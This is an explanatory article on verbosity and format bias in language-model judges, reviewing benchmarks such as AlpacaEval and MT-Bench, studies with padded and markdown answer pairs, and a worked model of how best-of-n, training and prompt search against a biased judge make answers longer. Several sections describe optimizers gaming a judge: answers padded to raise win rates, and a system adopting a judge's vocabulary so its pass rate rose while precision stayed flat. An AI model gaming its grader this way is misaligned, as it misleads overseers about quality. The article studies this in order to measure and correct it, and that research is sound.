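# Verbosity bias in language-model judges and length-controlled scoring under optimization

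## Language-model judges, win rates and optimization loops

Verbosity bias, also called length bias, is the tendency of an automatic grader to prefer a longer answer beyond what its content merits. The graders discussed here are LLM judges, which are large language models (LLMs) prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two. Format bias is a similar preference for headings, lists, bold text or other markup when the content is the same. When judges are used only to compare finished systems, these biases do little beyond distorting some rankings. But developers also use judges' scores to decide which prompt, draft or model version to keep, and using a judge that over-rewards long answers this way tends to produce more of them.

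Developers turned to LLM judges because open-ended requests have no answer key and human graders are slow and expensive. According to *AlpacaEval*, the chatbot benchmark's own page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a thousand human comparisons cost $300 and took about ten hours, while GPT-4 did the same work for under $14 in less than half an hour. On about 650 instructions, GPT-4 also agreed with the majority of the human annotators 69.2 per cent of the time, while a single annotator agreed with the others 65.7 per cent of the time.

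### What a judge receives and returns

In pairwise judging, the judge receives an instruction, two answers under neutral labels such as (a) and (b), and brief criteria for comparing them. It returns the label of the better answer, or a tie if the prompt allows one. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a paper on steering models towards safe behaviour, contains a typical prompt. The researchers ask GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to consider correctness, relevance, helpfulness, clarity, coherence and style, and to reply with the winner and a brief reason. They also tell it not to use response length or formatting as a substitute for judging meaning, which suggests that judges sometimes do.

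In single-answer scoring, the judge grades one answer on its own. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) uses a six-point scale, from 1 for an answer that is wrong or harmful or ignores the request, to 6 for one that is fully correct and complete and follows every instruction. It also lists separate criteria, one of which is that the answer contain no irrelevant, padded or fabricated content. MT-Bench, a 2023 set of 80 two-turn conversations, uses a scale from 1 to 10. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines the headline MT-Bench score as the average rating across all turns.

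When a judge grades one answer at a time, the grades bunch near the top of the scale. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro grade ten models on MT-Bench, and the mean grade was 9.58 out of 10, which leaves little room to distinguish a good model from a better one. Pairwise judging avoids this ceiling and also provides a second answer for comparing length, which several corrections for verbosity bias require.

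### From verdicts to a win rate

Suppose a candidate model answers 805 instructions, and the judge compares each answer with a fixed model's answer to the same instruction, the reference answer. The candidate wins 400 comparisons and ties 50. The usual convention counts a tie as half a win:

win rate = 100 × (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons = 100 × (400 + 25) / 805 ≈ 52.8 per cent

An evaluator can score a comparison using the judge's probabilities instead of just its verdict. A language model computes a probability for each token (roughly, a word) it might write next, so the evaluator can read off the probability of each of the two labels. If the judge gave 0.8 to the candidate's label and 0.2 to the other, the comparison counts as 0.8 of a win. The win rate is then the average probability, in per cent, that the judge prefers the candidate's answer to the reference answer.

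AlpacaEval, which began at Stanford University, works in this second way. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which has 805 instructions chosen to represent what people typed into a public demonstration of the Alpaca chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference answers and is also the judge. The win rate is easy to interpret because the reference model scores exactly 50 per cent against itself, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30 per cent into 70 per cent.

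AlpacaEval randomizes which answer the judge sees first, because LLM judges often favor one position. This works because the evaluator controls the order and can make it independent of everything else. Length is part of the answer itself, so randomizing the order does not remove length bias. The maintainers knew this early on and had already reworded the judge's prompt to weaken its preference for longer text, and they still list that preference among the benchmark's fundamental limitations. According to Dubois and colleagues, the original designers left length uncontrolled because human annotators showed a similar preference in the data they had analysed. This became a problem when AlpacaEval turned into a public leaderboard, because model builders could exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people. In 2024 the project made a length-controlled win rate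 its default figure. This is the win rate a regression predicts if the candidate's answers were as long as the reference answers.

Averaging over many instructions reduces noise a good deal, but it does not remove a bias such as a preference for length. Ayyagari ran the same judge ten times on identical inputs, with its settings fixed to make it as repeatable as possible, and about 5 per cent of the individual AlpacaEval verdicts still flipped between runs. Those flips mostly cancelled in the total, and no candidate went from beating the reference model to losing to it. A preference for length pushes many verdicts in the same direction, so the average of all 805 is still biased.

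### AlpacaEval in 2026

The public leaderboard has not been updated since December 27, 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide that describes the situation as of October 2026. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, listed the same date for the latest change to the repository when it checked in March 2025. The leaderboard therefore includes no frontier model from 2025 or 2026. The code has had small fixes since, and in August 2025 the maintainers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge.

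AlpacaEval's original judge, a GPT-4 Turbo snapshot, has been shut down or soon will be. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gave two shutdown dates for it, March 26 and October 23, 2026. By November, OpenAI no longer listed it among the models awaiting shutdown. The reference answers are saved as text, so anyone can still run the benchmark with another judge.

Researchers still report win rates from language-model judges, mostly to show that a new training method improves a model. In February 2026, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* still used the original judge and reported both the raw and the length-controlled win rate. In May, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* used GPT-4o mini as the judge and repeated its main test with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini. By September, *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* had used GPT-4.1-mini, and Ayyagari had used Gemini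 and three Claude models, reporting only the raw win rate. OpenAI also plans to shut down three of these replacement judges, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o mini, on January 14, 2027.

An AlpacaEval figure from 2026 means little unless the reader knows which judge produced it. Dubois and colleagues tried three judges on five models, and all three ranked the models in the same order, but Mistral Large's length-controlled win rate was 28.2 per cent with Claude 3 Opus as judge and 45.5 per cent when Mistral Large judged itself. Those five models were fairly far apart in ability. With ten models on Arena-Hard, a similar pairwise benchmark of 500 harder prompts, Ayyagari found that Gemini and the two Claude Sonnet judges disagreed on the order of 18 to 29 per cent of the model pairs, though some candidates' answers had been cut off at a length limit, which affected the figures. *Transitivity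 Meets Cyclicity* reports the same ranking of methods from each of its three judges, but all are GPT models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between judges from different companies would be.

### The optimization loop

A benchmark measures a system once. An optimizer measures it again and again, and changes it in between. Prompt optimization, the automated search for a better prompt, shows the steps most plainly:

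1. Propose. A program, often itself a language model, writes a changed version of the current prompt.
2. Generate. The model under study answers a batch of instructions with the new prompt in place.
3. Judge. An LLM judge scores the answers, and the program averages the scores.
4. Keep. If the average beats the best so far, the new prompt replaces the old one. Otherwise the program discards it. Then the loop starts again.

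Quality affects this loop only through step 3. If the judge scores longer answers higher, a prompt that lengthens answers can be kept in step 4 without improving anything else, even if no person or model intended it.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes three places where feedback from a scorer can change what a system produces: the model's weights, the selection among its outputs, and the text of its prompt. The paper is a conceptual framework with no new language-model experiments, but the distinction is useful for understanding how a scorer that rewards length can produce longer answers. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, to make high-scoring answers more probable, so the model gradually produces longer ones. Selection doesn't change the model. Its standard form, best-of-n, draws n candidate answers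 and keeps the one with the highest score, which favours wordier candidates. A prompt optimizer can add an instruction to elaborate.

Best-of-n selection, weight updates and prompt changes differ in how much they can alter a model's answers and in whether the effects last. Best-of-n can only return answers that the model was already able to write. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between its answers and the model's original ones is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 with natural logarithms. Selection is also done separately for each instruction, whereas new weights and new prompts affect every later user, including through any verbosity that optimization introduced. Prompts have the advantage that a person can read them and restore the old version.

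### Proxy score and quality

The number that an optimizer maximizes is a proxy score: a measured stand-in for the quality people want. With an LLM judge in the loop, the proxy score is the win rate or the average grade. Wahi writes J for the average quality of a system's answers and Ĵ for their average proxy score, and defines the gap between them as

g = Ĵ − J

Subtracting quality from the judge's score makes sense only if both are on the same scale, which win rates make possible. If careful human readers would prefer the candidate's answers in 50 per cent of cases and the judge prefers them in 60 per cent, the gap is 10 percentage points. Researchers cannot observe quality directly, so they approximate it with expert review, independent tests or public votes. Human raters also tend to favour long answers, so a study needs to state what its independent measure was.

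A judge's errors harm optimization when they vary with something the optimizer can change, and length is among the easiest things to change. A judge that gave one extra grade for every hundred extra words would change the ranking, and optimizing against its scores would favor longer answers. If the judge instead scored every answer one grade too high, the ranking would stay correct and optimization would still go in the right direction, so even a large error can be harmless.

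The gap can therefore widen during a search even if it was small at the start. The clearest sign of trouble is a proxy score that rises while an independent measure of quality falls, but quality can also stay the same. Wahi reports such a case from a production system that looked for defects. After a prompt change made the system adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of its explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, while its precision in identifying defects did not change. This is a single incident, reported second-hand, and it concerns wording rather than length, but verbosity bias works by the same mechanism.

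### Prompt length and answer length

In prompt optimization, "length" can refer to the prompt or the answer, and the two are easily confused. The optimizer changes the prompt's length directly by adding or cutting instructions, but affects the answer's length only indirectly. Verbosity bias concerns the length of the answer. An AlpacaEval judge receives the user's instruction and the two answers, and need not see the prompt being optimized.

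Dubois and colleagues measured what they call length gameability, which is how far a score moves when a model is merely told to be more concise or more verbose. They gave models one of two extra instructions. The verbose one is seven words long: "Answer with as much detail as possible." The concise one uses sixteen words to ask for brevity without loss of necessary information. The shorter instruction therefore asked for longer answers, and the raw win rate rose with answer length.

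Limiting the length of a prompt doesn't limit the length of the answer. An optimizer restricted to 50 words can still add "explain every step", which can make answers longer. Wahi makes the general point that a limit on tokens or edits constrains the prompt's text but not the behaviour it induces, since a one-line change can have a much larger effect than a long addition. There are good reasons to keep prompts short, chiefly that the model has to process the whole prompt on every call, but anyone worried about verbosity bias has to count the words in the answers.

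### An invented pair of answers

Suppose a user asks how to hard-boil eggs. One model answers, "Lower the eggs into boiling water, leave them for ten minutes, then cool them in cold water."

Another answers: "Hard-boiling eggs is simple once you know the steps. First, bring the water to the boil and lower the eggs into it. Next, leave the eggs in the boiling water for a total of ten minutes. Finally, when the ten minutes have passed, cool the eggs by placing them in cold water. Follow these steps and you will have hard-boiled eggs."

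The second answer is more than three times as long as the first, but a cook would do the same thing after reading either. A judge without verbosity bias would prefer the longer answer with probability 0.5, or slightly less if it took reading time into account. A judge with the bias might prefer it with probability 0.7. If all 805 comparisons went like this one, the more verbose model would have a win rate of 70 per cent against a reference model whose answers were just as informative, and a prompt optimizer choosing between the two styles would keep the prompt that produced the longer answers.

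## How strongly judges favour long and formatted answers

The two egg answers are a padded pair, which provides the most direct test for verbosity bias. A researcher lengthens an answer without adding facts and asks a judge which version is better. Published results range from a strong preference for longer answers to no preference, and some of this variation comes from differences between the tests rather than the judges.

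### Test designs

Padded pairs measure length bias only if the padding is worthless to the reader. Researchers usually have a language model write the padding, and the model may add an explanation that helps a beginner without adding a new fact. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) avoids this problem by repeating sentences from the original answer. Repetition is easy to spot, though, so a judge can pass this test and still favour subtler padding. The paper's judge, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 English comparisons and 10 of 40 Hindi ones. Each set of 40 comes from only ten original answers, so this is weak evidence of a difference between the languages.

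In truncated pairs, the researcher cuts a thorough answer short, so the longer version is better and a good judge should choose it. These pairs help distinguish good judgement from a general dislike of long answers. But a judge that always chose the longer text would also get every truncated pair right, so the results mean little without padded pairs.

To test for format bias, a researcher shows the judge the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. Any consistent preference must then come from the formatting. That preference may be reasonable, since headings can make a technical answer easier to follow, so the test also needs human readers for comparison.

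Researchers can also use ordinary answers instead of altered ones. They take pairs for which people have already chosen the better answer, and split them by whether that answer is the longer or the shorter one. The bias is the gap in the judge's accuracy:

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is right − accuracy when the shorter answer is right

A judge that ignores length should score about zero if both groups of pairs are equally hard, which the design does not guarantee. However, guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, so hard questions alone cannot easily explain an accuracy far below that on the pairs where the shorter answer is right.

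Some studies use only pairs where the wrong answer is longer, and count how often the judge picks the correct one. Some of the judge's mistakes will have nothing to do with length, because a judge that cannot do the arithmetic would also fail on answers of equal length. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by counting only the pairs that the judge got right before the extra length or formatting was added.

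### Five judges compared

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested the same five judges on pairs of answers that differed in padding, truncation or formatting: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B. The tests ran between April and June 2025, and these companies have since released newer models.

The padded set has 50 pairs, covering mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. The short answers average 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The judge can declare a tie, which is the ideal verdict here. Soumik's score is

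bias = share of pairs where the judge prefers the longer answer − share where it prefers the shorter one

and it runs from −1 to +1. A judge that chose the longer answer in 30 of the 50 pairs, the shorter one in 8 and a tie in 12 would score (30 − 8)/50 = +0.44. The markdown score works the same way, using 50 further pairs that each judge saw in both orders.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown | Chose the complete answer over the truncated one |
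|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 100% |

Llama and Gemini Pro clearly preferred the longer answers. The other length results are less certain, because with 50 pairs the margin of error can be as large as ±0.28. Claude's −0.12 is weak evidence of a preference for shorter answers, and Flash's +0.24 is borderline. Claude and GPT-4o still chose the complete answer in nearly all of the 25 truncated pairs, so they favour longer answers when the extra length adds content. For Llama and the two Gemini models, the truncated pairs are little evidence of a preference for content, since a judge that simply favoured length would also choose the complete answer.

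A judge can have format bias without measurable verbosity bias. Claude strongly favoured markdown but had no measurable preference for longer answers, so correcting for length alone would leave most of its bias in place.

The preference for markdown was generally strongest on technical and factual questions. Gemini Pro and Claude chose markdown every time in mathematics, but their preference scores were only +0.25 and 0.00 in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred plain prose (−0.45). This could mean that the judges were rewarding a real gain in readability, so Soumik and a second annotator judged 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose markdown 57 per cent of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini Pro chose it 97 per cent of the time, Flash 90, Claude 83 and Llama 73. GPT-4o, at 53 per cent, was close to the annotators.

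The two annotators agreed on only 53 per cent of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance, so they had no consistent preference. Soumik puts the margin of error on the human figure at 13 percentage points. That is too small to explain the results for Gemini Pro or Flash, though Llama's 73 per cent is only just outside it. Llama's figure probably understates its preference, because it chose plain prose in just 3 per cent of the pairs and otherwise mostly declared ties.

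The study has several weaknesses besides its size. It has a single author, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both the padded and the formatted pairs. In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, Flash's expanded version was shorter than the original. Soumik kept those pairs and counted preferences for the longer answer, which in those cases was the original. The markdown pairs test headings, lists and bold text together, so their effects cannot be separated.

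Some of the paper's claims also contradict its results. In the list of main claims, Soumik writes that all the judges preferred concise answers, but three of the five preferred longer ones. The statement seems to be left over from an earlier analysis that confused an answer's position with its length. Soumik also writes that format bias exceeds verbosity bias in every model, although Llama's length score is slightly higher than its markdown score.

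### What debiasing prompts changed

Soumik then tested whether better prompts would make the judges agree more often with people, using 400 MT-Bench comparisons that already had human verdicts. The baseline was a minimal prompt. One alternative told the judge to reason step by step before deciding. A combined version also asked for scores on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Soumik ran this version twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed.

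| Judge | Agreement with people, minimal → combined prompt | Preference for the longer answer, minimal → combined prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | −0.12 → +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | +0.24 → +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | −0.04 → +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | +0.40 → +0.32 |

The combined prompt brought Claude, Flash and Llama noticeably closer to human judgments, but four of the five judges also favoured longer answers more strongly. The samples are too small to be sure about any one judge, but there is no sign of a general reduction in verbosity bias. Asking for scores on completeness and depth may encourage a judge to reward longer text, although step-by-step reasoning alone had already moved GPT-4o's length preference from −0.04 to +0.26.

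Agreement with people is a poor check on verbosity bias because people tend to favour longer answers too. A judge can agree with them more often while becoming easier to sway with padding. Some of the gain in agreement may also have come from ties. The human verdicts were ties in 24 per cent of the comparisons. Flash and Llama declared ties in about 4 per cent with the minimal prompt, and in 16 and 20 per cent respectively with the combined prompt.

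The prompts had different effects on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, and which therefore more closely resembles what an optimizer might produce. On 200 of its pairs, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0 to 87.0 per cent, but the combined prompt lowered Llama's from 66.5 to 53.5 per cent. Soumik attributes losses of this kind to the order swap, which turned correct verdicts into ties. Step-by-step reasoning also reduced the preference for markdown, from +0.76 to +0.60 in Gemini Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 in Claude, but the bias remained large in both.

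### Judges released in 2026

Reports of verbosity bias go back to 2023, when GPT-4 was the usual judge. They include papers by Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench, and by Saito and colleagues. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which presents a benchmark for needless length, early studies found that GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two answers of comparable quality. In tests on trivial calculations, it preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

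Strong recent judges seldom prefer a wrong answer because it is longer or more heavily formatted. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 school mathematics problems to test whether extra length would lead judges to choose the wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 94.0 per cent of the time, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 95.0 per cent, and Google's smaller Gemma 4 26B only 76.4 per cent. In another 500 pairs, the wrong answer had typeset equations and step headings while the right one was plain text. The three judges chose the right answer in 97.6, 95.2 and 91.2 per cent of these pairs, respectively.

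It is hard to measure bias from these figures. Without each judge's accuracy on the same problems with answers of equal length, we can't tell how many of Gemma's errors came from length and how many from bad arithmetic. A judge that reliably rejects wrong answers may also still prefer the longer of two right ones, and an optimizer can exploit that preference without making any answer wrong.

Yin and colleagues also added a warning about the bias to the judge's prompt, but it barely helped. On the length test, accuracy rose from 94.0 to 95.2 per cent for Claude and fell slightly for the other two judges. On the formatting test, it fell slightly for all three. Warnings like the one in the *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* prompt may therefore achieve little on their own.

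Having the judge review its first verdict for signs of length bias and then decide again worked better, raising Gemma's accuracy from 76.4 to 91.6 per cent and Claude's from 94.0 to 98.6. When the review prompt asked about bias in general without mentioning length, Claude's accuracy reached only 94.8 per cent, so a second look alone does not explain Claude's gain. The review requires extra calls to the judge for every comparison.

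Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the most optimistic result in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, and found that the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011 for every judge. With this many comparisons, chance alone could produce a correlation of about 0.04, so the study detected no link between length and verdict. Norman and colleagues conclude that verbosity bias no longer deserves much emphasis under standard pairwise prompts, but caution that they tried only one prompt and switched off the models' built-in reasoning.

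A raw correlation is weak evidence because it does not control for quality. If the longer answers in a set happen to be worse, a judge that favours length can still show no correlation. The 21 judges include all five of Soumik's, and two of these, Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.0011 and 0.0025, even though both clearly preferred the longer answers in Soumik's test. The two studies used different prompts and answers, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but a near-zero correlation evidently does not guarantee that a judge will ignore padding.

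Some of the judges in use in 2025 therefore still favoured longer answers of similar quality, as earlier judges had. It remains unclear whether the 2026 models do too, because neither Yin and colleagues nor Norman and colleagues compared padded and unpadded answers of equal quality.

### Length or information?

Longer answers usually contain more information, so a judge that appears to favour length may be favouring information. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in judges that compare answers to questions about images. One of their examples asks for the name of a park in a photograph. One answer correctly states that the image does not show the name, while the other invents a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge preferred the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question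 directly, recognized that the image did not show one.

Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias and measure it with the same kind of accuracy gap as length bias. GPT-4o read each pair of answers without the image and decided which was more informative. On 100 pairs from each of two benchmarks, it agreed with human annotators 91 and 94 per cent of the time. The researchers then compared each judge's accuracy when the more informative answer was correct with its accuracy when that answer was wrong.

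As a judge on the larger benchmark, GPT-4o was right 85.3 per cent of the time when the more informative answer was better, but only 26.3 per cent of the time when it was worse. The second figure is far below chance, so GPT-4o must have favoured the more informative answer even when it was worse. The gap between the two figures is 59.0 percentage points, compared with a gap of 32.9 points for length. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gaps were 40.6 points for informativeness and 9.9 points for length.

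To remove the effect of length, the researchers had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and wordier phrasing, then kept only the pairs whose lengths were within five words of each other. GPT-4o's informativeness gap fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. About three-quarters or more of the bias therefore remained in these two judges when the lengths were nearly equal. That may be an overestimate, because the padding could have made the shorter answers less attractive.

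These numbers may not carry over to judges of text. The judges hardly used the images, and removing them lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy only from 66.5 to 65.5 per cent. A judge that neglects the evidence needed to check a claim can rely on little except how informative the answer sounds. Zou and colleagues also themselves corrected some of the human labels that determine which answers count as right.

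Their remedy is to have the judge correct the factual errors in both answers, merge the corrected versions into one reference, and compare the original answers with it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 26.3 to 45.3 per cent. It also cut the length gap from 32.9 to 20.3 points, although the method doesn't address length directly. This supports the idea that some apparent verbosity bias is a preference for information.

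### Where the preference comes from

Judges may learn to favour long answers from human preference data. Developers train models on people's choices between answers, and people often choose the longer one, as they did in AlpacaEval's data. The clearest evidence comes from reward models, which are trained on such choices to give an answer a numerical score. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* reports a 2023 finding that ordinary reward models can learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text does not help.

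Training on preferences does not always make a model favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models on mathematics problems with concise and verbose solutions. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7 per cent of the time when it was the verbose one and 49.5 per cent when it was the concise one. The four newer models were more accurate when the correct solution was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, scored 81.2 per cent in that case and 56.2 per cent when the correct solution was verbose. Four of Soumik's judges also chose markdown much more often than the two annotators did. Inherited human preference would explain that gap only if training exaggerates the preference or the people who supplied the training data liked markdown more than the annotators did.

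Judges also prefer longer answers because they contain more information, as the results from Zou and colleagues suggest. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes an analysis that attributes most of the advantage of longer answers to this extra information. Judges' instructions often encourage the preference. For example, Zou and colleagues quote a common prompt in which the judge is told to consider "depth, and level of detail". But information cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama and Gemini Pro also preferred longer answers in a set designed to add no new facts.

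Judges might also treat length and tidy formatting as signs that the writer took care. The markdown pairs fit this idea because they show that appearance alone can change a verdict, but the judge could equally be predicting what readers would find easier to use. None of these experiments measures whether a judge associates length with effort, so this explanation has the least support.

### Is a preference for detail a bias?

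A judge can be right to prefer a longer answer, because it may tell the reader more. Zhou and colleagues define bias in a way that allows for this. They say a verdict should depend only on how well each answer does the task. A judge is biased if changing something irrelevant to the task, such as length or formatting, systematically changes its verdicts while the quality of the answers stays the same. By this definition, a judge should reward useful detail and is biased if it rewards padding.

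The definition also separates bias from ordinary error. A judge that prefers a detailed wrong answer because it missed the mistake may not be biased toward detail. Zou and colleagues argue that their judges could often recognize the mistake, since the same models gave the right answer when asked directly. They give examples but no count, so it is unclear how many of the wrong verdicts involved mistakes the judge could recognize.

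The objection is strongest where readers differ. An extra explanation may be padding to an expert but helpful to a beginner, so no test can classify it correctly for both. Anyone optimizing against a judge needs to know whether it favours the extra text or formatting more than the intended readers would. Four of Soumik's five judges favoured markdown more than the two human annotators did. Soumik collected no human verdicts on the padded pairs, so we can't make the same comparison for length.

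## How optimization makes text longer

Even a judge's modest preference for length can make text much longer, because each round of search starts from the longer text the last round produced. A small calculation shows how quickly this adds up and why answers keep growing after they stop improving.

### A judge with one bias

Suppose a model's possible answers to an instruction vary in quality, Q, and in length, L. To put both on one scale, measure each in standard deviations from its average, and assume that they are independent and follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. The judge's score is

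S = Q + 0.5 × L

A one-standard-deviation increase in length therefore raises the score half as much as the same increase in quality. The judge is still fairly good, since its scores correlate with quality at 0.89.

Now draw 16 answers and keep the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a variance of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 and so a standard deviation of about 1.118, which puts the winner 1.766 × 1.118 ≈ 1.97 above the average score. Quality and length share that advantage in proportion to their weights:

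quality gain = 1.97 × 1 / 1.25 ≈ 1.58

length gain = 1.97 × 0.5 / 1.25 ≈ 0.79

A judge without the bias would have raised quality by 1.77 and left length unchanged. The gain with the biased judge is only about a tenth smaller, so a developer who checked the quality of the winners would probably be satisfied. But the winners are also longer. If answers averaged 200 words before selection, with a standard deviation of 60, the winners average about 247.

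Drawing more answers slowly increases both gains and keeps their ratio at two to one. The best of 1,000 would be 2.90 better and 1.45 longer than average.

### Repeated rounds

Prompt optimizers and training runs repeat this step many times, and each round's candidates resemble the previous winner. If the candidates kept varying as much as before, every round would add another 1.58 to quality and 0.79 to length. Quality can't keep growing like this for long, because an answer has only so many errors to correct and gaps to fill. Once most candidates are correct and complete, they differ little in quality, but their lengths can still vary as much as before.

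To represent this, let σ be the spread of quality among the candidates, which was 1 in the first round, and keep the spread of length at 1. One round of best-of-16 then adds

quality gain = 1.766 × σ² / √(σ² + 0.25)

length gain = 1.766 × 0.5 / √(σ² + 0.25)

As σ shrinks, the quality gain falls towards zero and the length gain rises towards 1.766. These are the running totals if σ halves after every round:

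| Round | Spread of quality, σ | Total quality gain | Total length gain | Total score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 1.97 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.20 | 2.04 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.40 | 3.62 | 4.21 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 2.45 | 5.33 | 5.12 |

The fourth round adds 0.05 to quality and 1.71 to length. When the candidates are about equally good, their scores differ mainly because of length, so the winner is usually one of the longest. Answers that began at 200 words now average about 520. The score still rises by 0.91 in that round, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

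Quality levels off here without falling, because the model leaves out the effort of reading. If every extra standard deviation of length reduced quality for readers by 0.1, the net gains after the four rounds would be 1.50, 2.00, 2.04 and 1.92. The fourth round would then make the answers worse while raising their score. Wahi calls this rise and fall the familiar overoptimization curve, but notes that an imperfect score can also lead to steady improvement or immediate decline.

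Real judges probably stop rewarding extra length at some point, which would slow the drift. Length and quality are also related, since a fuller explanation is sometimes the better answer, so part of the growth would be useful. The figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for any particular judge.

### Selection, training and prompt search

Selection, training and prompt search differ in how far they can take this drift. Wahi's comparison of the three is mathematical, not experimental.

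Best-of-n selection has a built-in ceiling. Even a judge that scored nothing but length could lengthen answers by only 1.77 standard deviations with 16 draws. Wahi uses a standard inequality to turn a limit on divergence, such as the one that Beirami and colleagues (2025) established for best-of-n, into a limit on how much the gap between score and quality can change. If the judge's errors span a range of M and the divergence from the model's original answers is d, the gap changes by at most

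M × √(d/2)

The bound is 0.56M for 4 draws and 0.96M for 16. But the gap can never change by more than M, so from 20 draws upwards the bound rules nothing out. It also covers errors of every kind and doesn't indicate whether the answers will drift towards length.

Training has no such ceiling. Developers often add a penalty that discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. In theory, the optimal model under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(λS) and rescales, where S is the answer's score and λ grows as the penalty weakens. In the small model above, this raises average quality by λ and average length by λ/2. At a divergence of 1.835, the limit for best-of-16, λ is about 1.71. A single answer is then 0.86 standard deviations longer on average than before training, close to the 0.79 from selecting the best of 16. If a developer weakened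 the penalty until λ = 4, the increase would be two standard deviations. Wahi uses the same formula but cautions that it simplifies training and does not capture how a neural network learns.

Prompt search has no equivalent of the best-of-n bound either, since a cap on the prompt's length does not cap the change in behaviour.

The route that does the most harm depends on which answers the scorer scores wrongly. Wahi illustrates this with an exact calculation over five possible answers, whose average quality starts at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version, the scorer overrates two rare, poor answers. Best-of-n first raises average quality to about 0.68, but as the number of draws increases, it converges on one of the poor answers and quality falls towards 0.10. A restricted adjustment that stands in for prompting ends at 0.60, because it cannot concentrate entirely on one rare answer.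 In the other version, the scorer overrates the most common answer, which is worthless, and the same restricted adjustment lowers quality to 0.04.

Verbosity is probably closer to the second version. Chat models already write long answers often, so optimization can make them more common without moving the model far from its original behaviour. Limits on how far the model may move would then do little to prevent verbosity.

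### Evidence from answers

Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, observed responses getting longer while they searched for a prompt that would make a model more helpful. They scored responses with a reward model rather than an LLM judge. For each user's question, they kept the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring responses, updating this pool after each round. They showed Gemini 1.0 Pro the best two as examples and asked it for another, while a parallel search used the worst two to find worse responses. After the search, a language model compared the best and worst responses to a few questions and wrote an instruction to encourage the best.

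The longest responses in the pools grew steadily each round, while the shortest fluctuated. The correlation between length and reward also rose sharply. Fu and colleagues took this as a sign of possible over-optimization and stopped after three rounds. The small model produces a similar rise, from 0.45 in the first round to 0.89 in the third, because length explains more of the score once quality varies less. But part of the increase may come from the experiment's design, since keeping only the best and worst responses tends to strengthen an existing correlation.

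One of the questions asks how to invest in a 401(k), an American workplace pension. The best response began as a short paragraph with a reward of 3.44. After one round, it had become a numbered list with bold headings, extra tips and a closing summary, and its reward had risen to 5.48. The next version was even longer and reached 6.54. Some of the new material was useful, such as the annual contribution limit and the advice to take advantage of employers' matching payments. Fu and colleagues relied mainly on reward models both to guide the search and to measure quality, so their results don't distinguish useful additions from padding.

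The search then turned this preference for length into reusable instructions. The resulting prompt for helpfulness tells the model to give "informative and detailed answers", go beyond basic answers, anticipate follow-up questions, and add examples and analogies. The opposite prompt, meant to produce unsafe and useless answers, begins with "Avoid elaboration".

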